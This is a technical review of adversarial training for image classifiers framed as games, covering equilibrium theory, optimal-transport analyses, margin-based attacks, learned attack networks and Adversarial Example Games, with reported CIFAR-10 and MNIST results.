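Combining the networks' outputs deterministically can work better than choosing a network at random. If an attacker has three possible moves and each of three networks errs on a different one, a random choice fails a third of the time, but a majority vote is always right. The vote is itself a classifier with more capacity than its members. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) applies a similar idea to classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. It fixes the random values in advance, takes a majority vote over them, and proves that with enough values the vote's error under attack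 stays closely related to the original classifier's.

But a vote cannot help in the original two-sided game, because it always agrees with one of the two classifiers. Averaging their scores can even increase the error. Suppose a positive score is correct and a negative one is wrong. One network scores 1 on the first image and −3 on the second, and the other scores −3 on the first and 1 on the second. The average is −1 on both images, so the combined classifier gets both wrong, while a network chosen at random gets one right. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that choosing a network at random never gives a higher worst-case error than the worst network alone, and constructs a case where averaging does.

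### A linear game that best responses fail to solve

Even when a pure equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, show this for linear classifiers. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each feature $x_i$ has mean $y\mu_i$ and is independent of the others once $y$ is known. The classifier chooses weights $w$ to minimise

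$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w \cdot (x + \delta))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

and the attacker can shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \epsilon$, since the attacker can then cancel its average relation to the label.

An equilibrium exists in which the attacker shifts each robust feature by $\epsilon$ towards the wrong class, and each non-robust feature by exactly enough to make its mean zero. The non-robust features are then pure noise, so the best classifier gives them zero weight. The attacker cannot gain by shifting them further, because changes to them no longer affect the loss.

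Every other equilibrium has the same classifier. At an equilibrium the weights must minimise the worst-case loss, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w \cdot x + \epsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

A weight $w_i$ on a non-robust feature raises the average of the second expression inside the maximum by at least $|w_i|(\epsilon - |\mu_i|)$, which is never negative. It also adds noise, which cannot lower the average of a convex function. Setting $w_i$ to zero therefore never raises the expected loss, and it reduces the penalty on the weights. The whole objective is strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser.

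This equilibrium depends on the attacker's indifference to useless moves. If each shift slightly reduced the attacker's payoff, the attacker would stop shifting features with zero weight. Those features would become informative again, the classifier would start using them, and the equilibrium would disappear.

Now suppose the players take turns making exact best responses. Take a feature with $\mu_i = 0.01$ and a positive weight, and let $\epsilon = 0.02$. The attacker shifts the feature's mean in the positive class from 0.01 to −0.01, so the next classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the mean to 0.03 instead, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the weight penalty is large enough, under some further conditions on the data.

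They compared this procedure with minimising the worst-case loss directly, which is possible because a linear classifier's worst perturbation has a formula. Their artificial data had one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features with the values above. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation reached 70% on both, the accuracy expected at equilibrium.

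On MNIST zeros and ones, with $\epsilon = 64/255$ and five gradient steps against each fixed attack, alternating training reached about 20% robust accuracy after ten rounds, while direct minimisation reached about 80%. With one gradient step per attack, the two methods did about equally well. Each additional step initially lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by roughly ten points.

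By Danskin's theorem, the classifier's first gradient step against a fixed worst-case perturbation also follows the gradient of the worst-case loss, except where several perturbations tie. After that step, the perturbation is out of date, and further steps overfit to it. Standard adversarial training computes a new attack for every update, so it avoids the failure that Balcan and colleagues prove for exact best responses.

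### Unrestricted classifiers and optimal transport

Some theory places no limit on the classifier's capacity. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) models a classifier that can assign any probability to each class at each input, and whose loss is the probability of a wrong answer.

Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, as in the Wasserstein distance. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution of class $i$, scaled so that its total mass is the share of the data in that class. The attacker changes it to $\nu_i$ at a cost of $C(\mu_i, \nu_i)$. If the attacker goes first, the best classifier names the most common class at each location, so the attacker's problem is

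$$\max_{\nu} \Big[1 - \int \max_i \nu_i(x)\, dx - \sum_i C(\mu_i, \nu_i)\Big].$$

The integral is the classifier's accuracy. Kim and Kwon build on earlier proofs that the classifier can guarantee the same value by going first, and that both players have optimal strategies. The usual attacker is a special case, in which the penalty is zero for moves of up to $\epsilon$ and infinite for longer ones.

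With two classes, this attacker pairs inputs from different classes that are at most $2\epsilon$ apart and moves both to a point between them. The classifier can only guess there, so the error equals the largest mass of one class that the attacker can pair with the other. This pairing is called partial transport because some mass may stay unpaired. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, the attacker can pair all the data, so the error is ½, which the constant classifier also reaches.

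Kim and Kwon cite a proof that some deterministic classifier is always optimal for two classes, but this can fail for three. For example, three equally common classes could sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of $1.9\epsilon$ in Euclidean distance. The attacker can bring any two classes together but not all three, because the centre is about $1.1\epsilon$ from each corner. A deterministic classifier can protect only one class completely, so its error is at least ⅔. A classifier that tosses a coin to choose between two classes wherever they can meet has an error of ½. The attacker can force an error of ½ by sending half of each class to meet each of the other two. Unlimited capacity therefore does not always restore a pure equilibrium.

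Randomising can help the classifier even with two classes if the attacker is penalised for the distance it moves an input. Suppose two equally common classes lie at 0 and 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance. Against any deterministic classifier, the attacker can achieve a payoff (error minus penalty) of at least ½. Suppose instead that the classifier predicts the class at 1 with probability $x$ at each point $x$ between 0 and 1. Moving an input from 0 to $x$ then gives the attacker a payoff of $x - x^2$, which is at most ¼, and the same limit applies to inputs that start at 1. This agrees with the claim of Pinot and colleagues about attackers that are penalised for their moves.

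Most of the results in Kim and Kwon concern what happens when the players see only a sample of the data. Here the hard limit of $\epsilon$ causes trouble. In one of their examples, three equally common classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with $\epsilon = 1$ and distance measured by adding the differences in the two coordinates. The attacker can move all three to the origin, so the lowest worst-case error is ⅔. If the class at (−1, 0) lies even slightly further left, the others can no longer meet it, and the error falls to ⅓. (Kim and Kwon say that an optimal classifier must give each class probability ⅓ at the origin, but one that always names the same class also has an error of ⅔.)

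They therefore use smooth costs such as $(d/\epsilon)^p$ with $p > 1$, where $d$ is the distance moved. As $p$ grows, the cost approaches the hard limit of $\epsilon$ on that distance. They prove that the optimal attack is unique if the classes have densities and connected supports. For two classes, the optimal classifier is also unique, apart from a degenerate case. As the sample grows, equilibria computed from samples have subsequences that converge to an equilibrium for the true distribution.

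Kim and Kwon also prove a central limit theorem. The optimal risk on a sample of $n$ inputs varies around its expected value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, with an approximately normal distribution. The expected value may differ from the true risk, so they add noise to the inputs and prove another version centred on the true risk. However, the bound on the extra risk of a classifier learned from the sample shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d \ge 3$ dimensions. This rate is impractical for images, as is the similar rate for GANs.

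The optimal robust classifier for two classes can also be close to the Bayes classifier, the most accurate ordinary one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, measure the largest distance between the regions that the two classifiers label positive, within any bounded part of the input space. This distance is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and of order $\epsilon$ if it is smooth. An earlier bound of $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ was almost uninformative for high-dimensional data. The new result assumes that the densities vary smoothly near the boundary and clearly favour one class on each side.

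Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier examples where no linear classifier is both robust and accurate, and argue that a richer class of classifiers can avoid much of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They extend the result to finite samples, but the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. Neither theory shows that gradient training of a real network finds these classifiers.

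### Different losses for the attacker and the classifier

The theorems above mostly concern classification error, whereas the attacker in adversarial training usually maximises cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game*, argue that only the classifier should use cross-entropy. Suitably scaled cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the classifier can limit the error by lowering cross-entropy, but an attacker who raises cross-entropy may not raise the error.

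For example, suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, the second class 0.09, and each of the others 0.10. Another gives the correct class 0.49, the second class 0.51, and the others 0. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first perturbation and 0.71 for the other, so an attacker maximising it chooses the first perturbation, even though the classifier's answer is still correct.

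Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the margin instead,

$$\max_{j \ne y}\big[f_j(x + \delta) - f_y(x + \delta)\big],$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ before conversion to a probability. If the largest value over the perturbation set is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes a mistake. If it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The classifier then minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed input. The two players no longer optimise the same quantity, as with the non-saturating GAN loss, although both objectives still stand in for classification error. With only two classes the change makes no difference, because cross-entropy always rises with the margin.

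Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 that means nine searches per image. They trained ResNet-18 networks with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and tested both the checkpoint that did best on validation data and the last one. APGD in the table is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Training attack | Clean, best / last | 40-step PGD, best / last | APGD, best / last |
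|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% / 83.2% | 45.9% / 39.5% | 44.4% / 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% / 85.3% | 45.2% / 45.0% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% / 81.7% | 49.2% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

Training with BETA almost eliminated robust overfitting, but at the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA and 10-step PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy. The decline in robust accuracy with PGD training was also much smaller when measured with APGD than with 40-step PGD.

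As a test attack with 30 steps and no restarts, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks. A version of APGD that, like BETA, targets each wrong class did equally well or slightly better with the same number of steps. These results support attacking one wrong class at a time but give no particular reason to prefer BETA.

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy. Their training experiments use only one dataset and one network architecture, and they do not compare BETA with methods designed to prevent overfitting. Adversarial weight perturbation and ReBAT also stop most or all robust overfitting, so changing the attacker's loss is not the only remedy.

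## Training the attacker as a neural network

FGSM and PGD compute the perturbation for each image from scratch. An attack network instead learns a single function that turns any image into a perturbation, while the classifier trains against it. This is the closest that adversarial training comes to a GAN, because both players are networks that keep their parameters between rounds. But the attacker has to use the same parameters for every image, a constraint that does not apply when it runs a separate search for each one.

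### One round of training

Let $g_\phi$ be an attack network with parameters $\phi$. Its last layer usually applies the tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by $\epsilon$, so every output falls inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, train such a network together with a classifier. Leaving out the random part of their method for now, one round goes as follows:

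1. The algorithm draws a batch of labelled images (64 in their experiments) and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at each image.
2. The attack network receives each image with its gradient and returns a perturbation.
3. The classifier labels the perturbed images, which gives an average loss.
4. Backpropagation finds the slope of this loss in the parameters of both networks.
5. The classifier takes a step that lowers the loss, and the attack network takes a step that raises it.

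For a single image, the attack network's gradient in step 4 is

$$J_\phi g_\phi(x)^\top \, \nabla_x L(\theta, x + g_\phi(x), y),$$

where the matrix $J_\phi g_\phi(x)$ gives the movement of the perturbation as $\phi$ changes. A GAN generator's gradient has the same form, with the discriminator in place of the classifier. An attack network therefore depends on the classifier's input gradient, just as PGD does, and gradient masking can mislead both.

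The tanh layer can also weaken this gradient. It multiplies the gradient for each pixel by $1 - \tanh^2$, which is about 0.02 once the pixel has moved by 99% of $\epsilon$. If the classifier then changes so that the pixel should move the other way, the attack network is slow to adjust.

Like a discriminator, the attack network takes one step per batch, so it stays near a best response only if the classifier changes slowly. Dong and colleagues extend Danskin's theorem to their setting, but the theorem requires a globally optimal attack, which a single step doesn't provide. Simultaneous steps of this kind also made the one-parameter GAN spiral away from its equilibrium.

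### The gap between shared and separate attacks

Whatever its parameters, an attack network returns one allowed perturbation for each image, and that perturbation cannot do more damage than the worst one in $S$. Averaging over $n$ images and then choosing the best parameters gives

$$\sup_\phi \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, x_i + g_\phi(x_i), y_i) \;\le\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

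The right side is the usual objective of adversarial training. The gap, which is the right side minus the left, measures how much less damage the attacker does by using one network from a fixed class for all images. It is zero when networks in the class can come arbitrarily close to the worst-case loss on every image at once.

A large enough network could close the gap on a training set by memorising a perturbation for each image, although it would have to relearn them whenever the classifier changed. A much smaller network is enough for some classifiers, such as linear ones, for which the worst perturbation is $-y\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ for every image with label $y$. An attacker that receives the label only has to store one pattern of signs.

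The attacker network's inputs matter as much as its size. Suppose a classifier has the single weight $w = 1$, the inputs are 1 with label +1 and −1 with label −1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Choosing the perturbation separately for each input moves both towards 0 and raises the average logistic loss from 0.313 to 0.474. An attacker that receives neither the input nor the label has to shift both points in the same direction, which raises the loss on one and lowers it on the other. The highest average loss it can reach is 0.338, and adding parameters cannot raise that limit.

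An attack network may also fall short of the left side because it is not fully trained. PGD's search is imperfect too, so an attack network can outperform it if the gap is small and training has found perturbations that PGD misses.

The gap between a restricted attacker and one that chooses a perturbation for each image can hide a complete lack of robustness. If there are 100 possible perturbations and each fools a different 1% of the images, an attacker that must use the same one on every image causes 1% error, while one that chooses for each image causes 100%. A classifier trained against the first attacker looks almost perfect, and training that attacker better would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a generator with repetitive output can fool every discriminator of limited size. Gradient masking differs because a better search can expose it.

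The gap also depends on the classifier, and training lowers only the left side of the inequality. A gap that starts small can therefore grow as the classifier learns to resist the attacks the network can produce.

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) treat attack networks as a limited subset of all possible attacks, and the architecture determines the subset's size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that training a classifier against one class of attack left it partly vulnerable to others. For example, a classifier trained against gradient attacks was less robust to attack networks.

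They also point to an error in the classifier's update. Danskin's theorem lets the classifier ignore how its own update changes the attack, but only at a worst perturbation. For a single gradient step of size $\eta$, Hamm and Mehra show that accounting for the change amounts to adding the penalty

$$\frac{\eta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image. On MNIST, a classifier trained with this penalty resisted fresh FGSM attacks better than one that had gone through 80 rounds of attack and retraining. In those rounds, each classifier withstood the attack it had just trained on but often failed against the next.

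### Four kinds of attack network

Lee, Han and Lee introduced an early method for training the attacker as a neural network, the Generative Adversarial Trainer, in 2017. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) describes it as FGSM with a network in place of the sign function. The network receives the loss gradient at an image and returns a perturbation, whose length is penalized instead of being subject to a hard limit. The classifier trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

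In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe their attack network as a learned optimiser. The simplest version receives only the image. Another also receives the loss gradient, and a third applies the same network twice, recomputing the gradient in between, like two steps of PGD. Dong and colleagues cite a finding from this line of work that using the image alone can give poor results.

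Jiang and colleagues argue that a shared network can learn patterns common to many perturbations, which should save computation. They also criticise hand-designed attacks because training on poor perturbations can make the two players cycle. But a learned attack is also approximate and could fail in the same way.

The method of Dong and colleagues is called adversarial distributional training. For each image, the attacker produces a distribution of perturbations,

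$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(\mu + \sigma r),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ contain a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel value and $r$ is Gaussian noise. Because an attacker gains nothing by randomising against a fixed classifier, the distribution could otherwise shrink to a single perturbation, so the objective adds a small multiple of its entropy, which rewards variety.

One version finds $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each image, with seven gradient steps and five random samples per step. Two "amortised" versions replace this search with an attack network that receives the image and the loss gradients at the clean and FGSM-perturbed images. The explicit version outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, while the implicit version takes 64 random numbers as an extra input and outputs a perturbation directly, so its distribution need not be Gaussian before the tanh.

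In Robustness-via-Synthesis, the method of Baytaş and Deb, the attack network receives only 640 random numbers. It learns to maximise the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal features on clean and perturbed images. In each round, the attack network takes one step and produces new perturbations, and the classifier trains on them. The classifier's loss includes the same distance as a penalty, so the classifier learns to keep the two sets of features close.

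| Method | Attack network's input | Output | Attack network's objective | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Trainer | Loss gradient | One perturbation | Classifier's loss, less a penalty on length | One input gradient |
| Jiang and colleagues | Image, usually with loss gradient | One perturbation | Classifier's loss | Up to two input gradients |
| Amortised adversarial distributional training | Image and two loss gradients | A distribution of perturbations | Classifier's loss plus entropy | Two input gradients |
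| Robustness-via-Synthesis | Random numbers | A perturbation for each random vector | Distance between internal features | No input gradient |

Each method also needs a pass through the attack network, and updating that network requires backpropagation through the classifier. Even so, Dong and colleagues found that both amortised versions trained nearly twice as fast as seven-step PGD. Their separate search was almost five times slower than PGD.

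Baytaş and Deb replaced tanh with clipping because tanh pushed most pixels to the limits of the allowed range, which they thought reduced variety. But clipping passes back no gradient once a value goes beyond the limit. Perturbations at the limits also may not be a weakness, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained equally robust classifiers with a version of PGD that used only the corners of the ball.

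*LAS-AT* (2022) uses a "strategy network" to select attack settings for each image. The attack then uses those settings to search for a perturbation. The network therefore doesn't have to represent the perturbations, which should make its size less of a constraint. The paper reports better results than its baselines on three benchmark datasets.

### How robust the resulting classifiers are

Dong and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with several methods, using $\epsilon = 8/255$. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all six attacks in their main test.

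| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 86.9% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Separate distributions | 86.9% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| Amortised, explicit | 87.8% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Amortised, implicit | 88.0% | 64.9% | 52.3% | 51.2% | 49.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 88.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% | 47.1% | – |

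The amortised versions beat PGD training by about 1.5 to 2 points. An attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs was less effective than PGD, so there was no sign of gradient masking. However, these results are from 2020 and do not include AutoAttack.

The last row comes from a reimplementation by Dong and colleagues, who could not reproduce the published scores. Baytaş and Deb list the original's scores as 54.3% against 20-step PGD and 52.1% against 100-step PGD. The reimplemented attack network had the same architecture as in the amortised methods, except that it produced only one perturbation per image. The resulting classifier did best against FGSM and worst against PGD, which suggests that varied perturbations helped.

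Other evidence on variety is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that giving entropy more weight improved robustness up to a point and then reduced it. Baytaş and Deb also report results for a 2019 method by Jang and colleagues, which gives the attack network random noise and a loss that rewards diversity. The classifier trained with this method had 78.9% clean accuracy and 38.4% accuracy against 100-step PGD. The classifiers and training settings differ between these studies, but a diversity loss doesn't guarantee a strong result.

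### How large the gap is in practice

Dong and colleagues also trained attack networks against already trained classifiers, which comes close to measuring the gap directly. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, while the explicit attack network reduced it to 9.2% and the implicit one to 9.8%. On a PGD-trained classifier, PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0%, the explicit network to 50.5% and the implicit one to 50.4%.

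The shared attack was therefore almost as strong as separate attacks on the robust classifier but clearly weaker on the ordinary one, possibly because a robust classifier's loss is closer to linear, so the gradients the attack network receives almost determine the best perturbation. The test used new images, so the differences also include any failure of the attack networks to generalise from their training images.

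In the training experiments, separate distributions gave slightly better robustness than amortised ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Dong and colleagues suspect that the attack network's limited capacity caused the difference. But the separate search also took more steps and used more samples, so incomplete optimisation could also be a cause.

Another experiment by Dong and colleagues counts against their capacity explanation. They repeated the comparison with TRADES, a loss that combines accuracy on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. With a low weight on the penalty, the explicit amortised version reached 50.8% accuracy against all attacks and the separate version 49.1%. With a higher weight, the two were almost equal. They did not vary the size of the attack network, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

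An attack network that receives only noise generates its perturbations without any information about the image, so the average loss it causes cannot exceed that of the best universal perturbation, a single perturbation added to every image. This limit applies to Robustness-via-Synthesis however large its attack network is.

Universal perturbations can be very effective against ordinary classifiers. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained networks that take only noise as input to attack seven fixed ImageNet classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 10 on the 0–255 scale. On average, the perturbations changed the predicted label of 78% to 96% of images, depending on the classifier. A loss term that pushed apart the classifier's outputs under different perturbations kept the attack network from generating the same perturbation repeatedly.

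Those classifiers could not adapt, but Baytaş and Deb trained theirs against the noise-only attacker. Without the feature-distance penalty in the classifier's loss, accuracy against 20-step PGD was only 24.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% on SVHN. Adding the penalty raised it to 57.5% and 60.5%. Most of the measured robustness therefore depended on the penalty. The low accuracy without it would be expected if the classifier had learned to resist universal perturbations but not those made for individual images.

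The scores with the penalty also warrant caution. The next table uses results reported by Baytaş and Deb to compare the full method on CIFAR-10 with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Test | Robustness-via-Synthesis | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.2% | 87.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.5% | 45.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 20 steps | 41.2% | 47.0% |
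| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 100 steps | 27.5% | 46.5% |

Robustness-via-Synthesis looks better against 20 steps of PGD but much worse against 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Its accuracy was still falling quickly as the number of steps grew, so its worst-case accuracy is probably below 27.5%. Accuracy stayed above 70% against perturbations computed on other networks, so those perturbations did not reveal the weakness.

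Feature scattering, the earlier method from which Baytaş and Deb took their feature distance, had a similar problem. It uses the distance to guide a gradient attack during training. Dong and colleagues found that a feature-scattering classifier had 70.9% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 37.5% against an attack that moves an image's internal features towards those of another class.

### Adversarial Example Games

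*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) puts an attacker in the GAN generator's place and a classifier in the discriminator's. This is the functional reading of the two games, except that the classifier has to give each attacked image its original label rather than separate real images from generated ones.

The aim is to attack a classifier that the attacker cannot inspect or query. The attacker knows only that it belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as networks with a certain architecture, and has data similar to its training set. The attacker therefore prepares for the classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ that best resists its perturbations:

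$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[\ell(f(g(x, y, z)), y)\big], \qquad d(g(x, y, z), x) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $g$ returns the attacked image, $z$ is random noise, $\ell$ is the loss and $d$ is a distance between images. The attacker moves first, whereas in ordinary adversarial training it moves second. Proposition 1 of Bose and colleagues states that the order makes no difference to the value of the game under four assumptions:

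- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is.
- The distance $d$ is convex.
- The attacker can use any measurable function that respects the distance limit.
- The class $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, so averaging the outputs of two classifiers in the class gives another member.

The proof replaces $g$ with the distribution of attacked images that $g$ produces. As in the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, the expected loss is linear in this distribution, and the possible distributions form a convex, compact set. Here the loss is also convex in the classifier, so Bose and colleagues can apply Fan's minimax theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's.

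The assumption about the attacker eliminates the gap between shared and separate attacks, so the value is the same as in ordinary adversarial training over $\mathcal{F}$. Under the assumption about $\mathcal{F}$, the classifier doesn't need a mixed strategy, because averaging can replace a random choice. This second assumption holds if $\mathcal{F}$ contains all measurable functions, or all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features, but it fails for neural networks of a fixed size because averaging two of them usually requires a larger network. Bose and colleagues say that they do not prove the result for neural networks, and they leave the convergence of gradient training open.

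For linear classifiers with logistic loss, they find the equilibrium exactly. The classifier minimises the worst-case loss, and if none of its weights is zero, the attacker shifts every image by $-y\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the vector of optimal weights. This deterministic attack moves the two classes uniformly towards each other, which works against linear classifiers because they depend mainly on the class means.

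Enlarging the class $\mathcal{F}$ never raises the loss that the attacker can guarantee, since it gives the classifier more possible replies. Bose and colleagues illustrated this on two crescent-shaped groups of points. The best attack against linear classifiers shifted each group as a whole, while the best attack against polynomial classifiers pushed the tips of the crescents together and achieved a lower loss.

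In Bose and colleagues' image experiments, the attacker took up to 20 steps on each batch, stopping early if it fooled the classifier, and then the classifier took one. The attacks were most effective when the classifier was also trained on adversarial examples, such as those generated by PGD. Bose and colleagues attribute this to a robust classifier giving the attacker a richer learning signal. This is another case where a stronger opponent helps the player that learns from its gradient.

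The trained attackers transferred well to ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. One trained against a VGG-16 network caused error rates of 85% to 98% on five architectures, compared with 59% to 65% for the best alternative. However, the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network rose only from 12.9% on clean images to 21.6% under attack. PGD with access to that network's parameters causes an error rate of about 54%, so a classifier that withstands these transferred attacks may still be vulnerable to a separate search for each image. Bose and colleagues left training robust classifiers with their game to future work.
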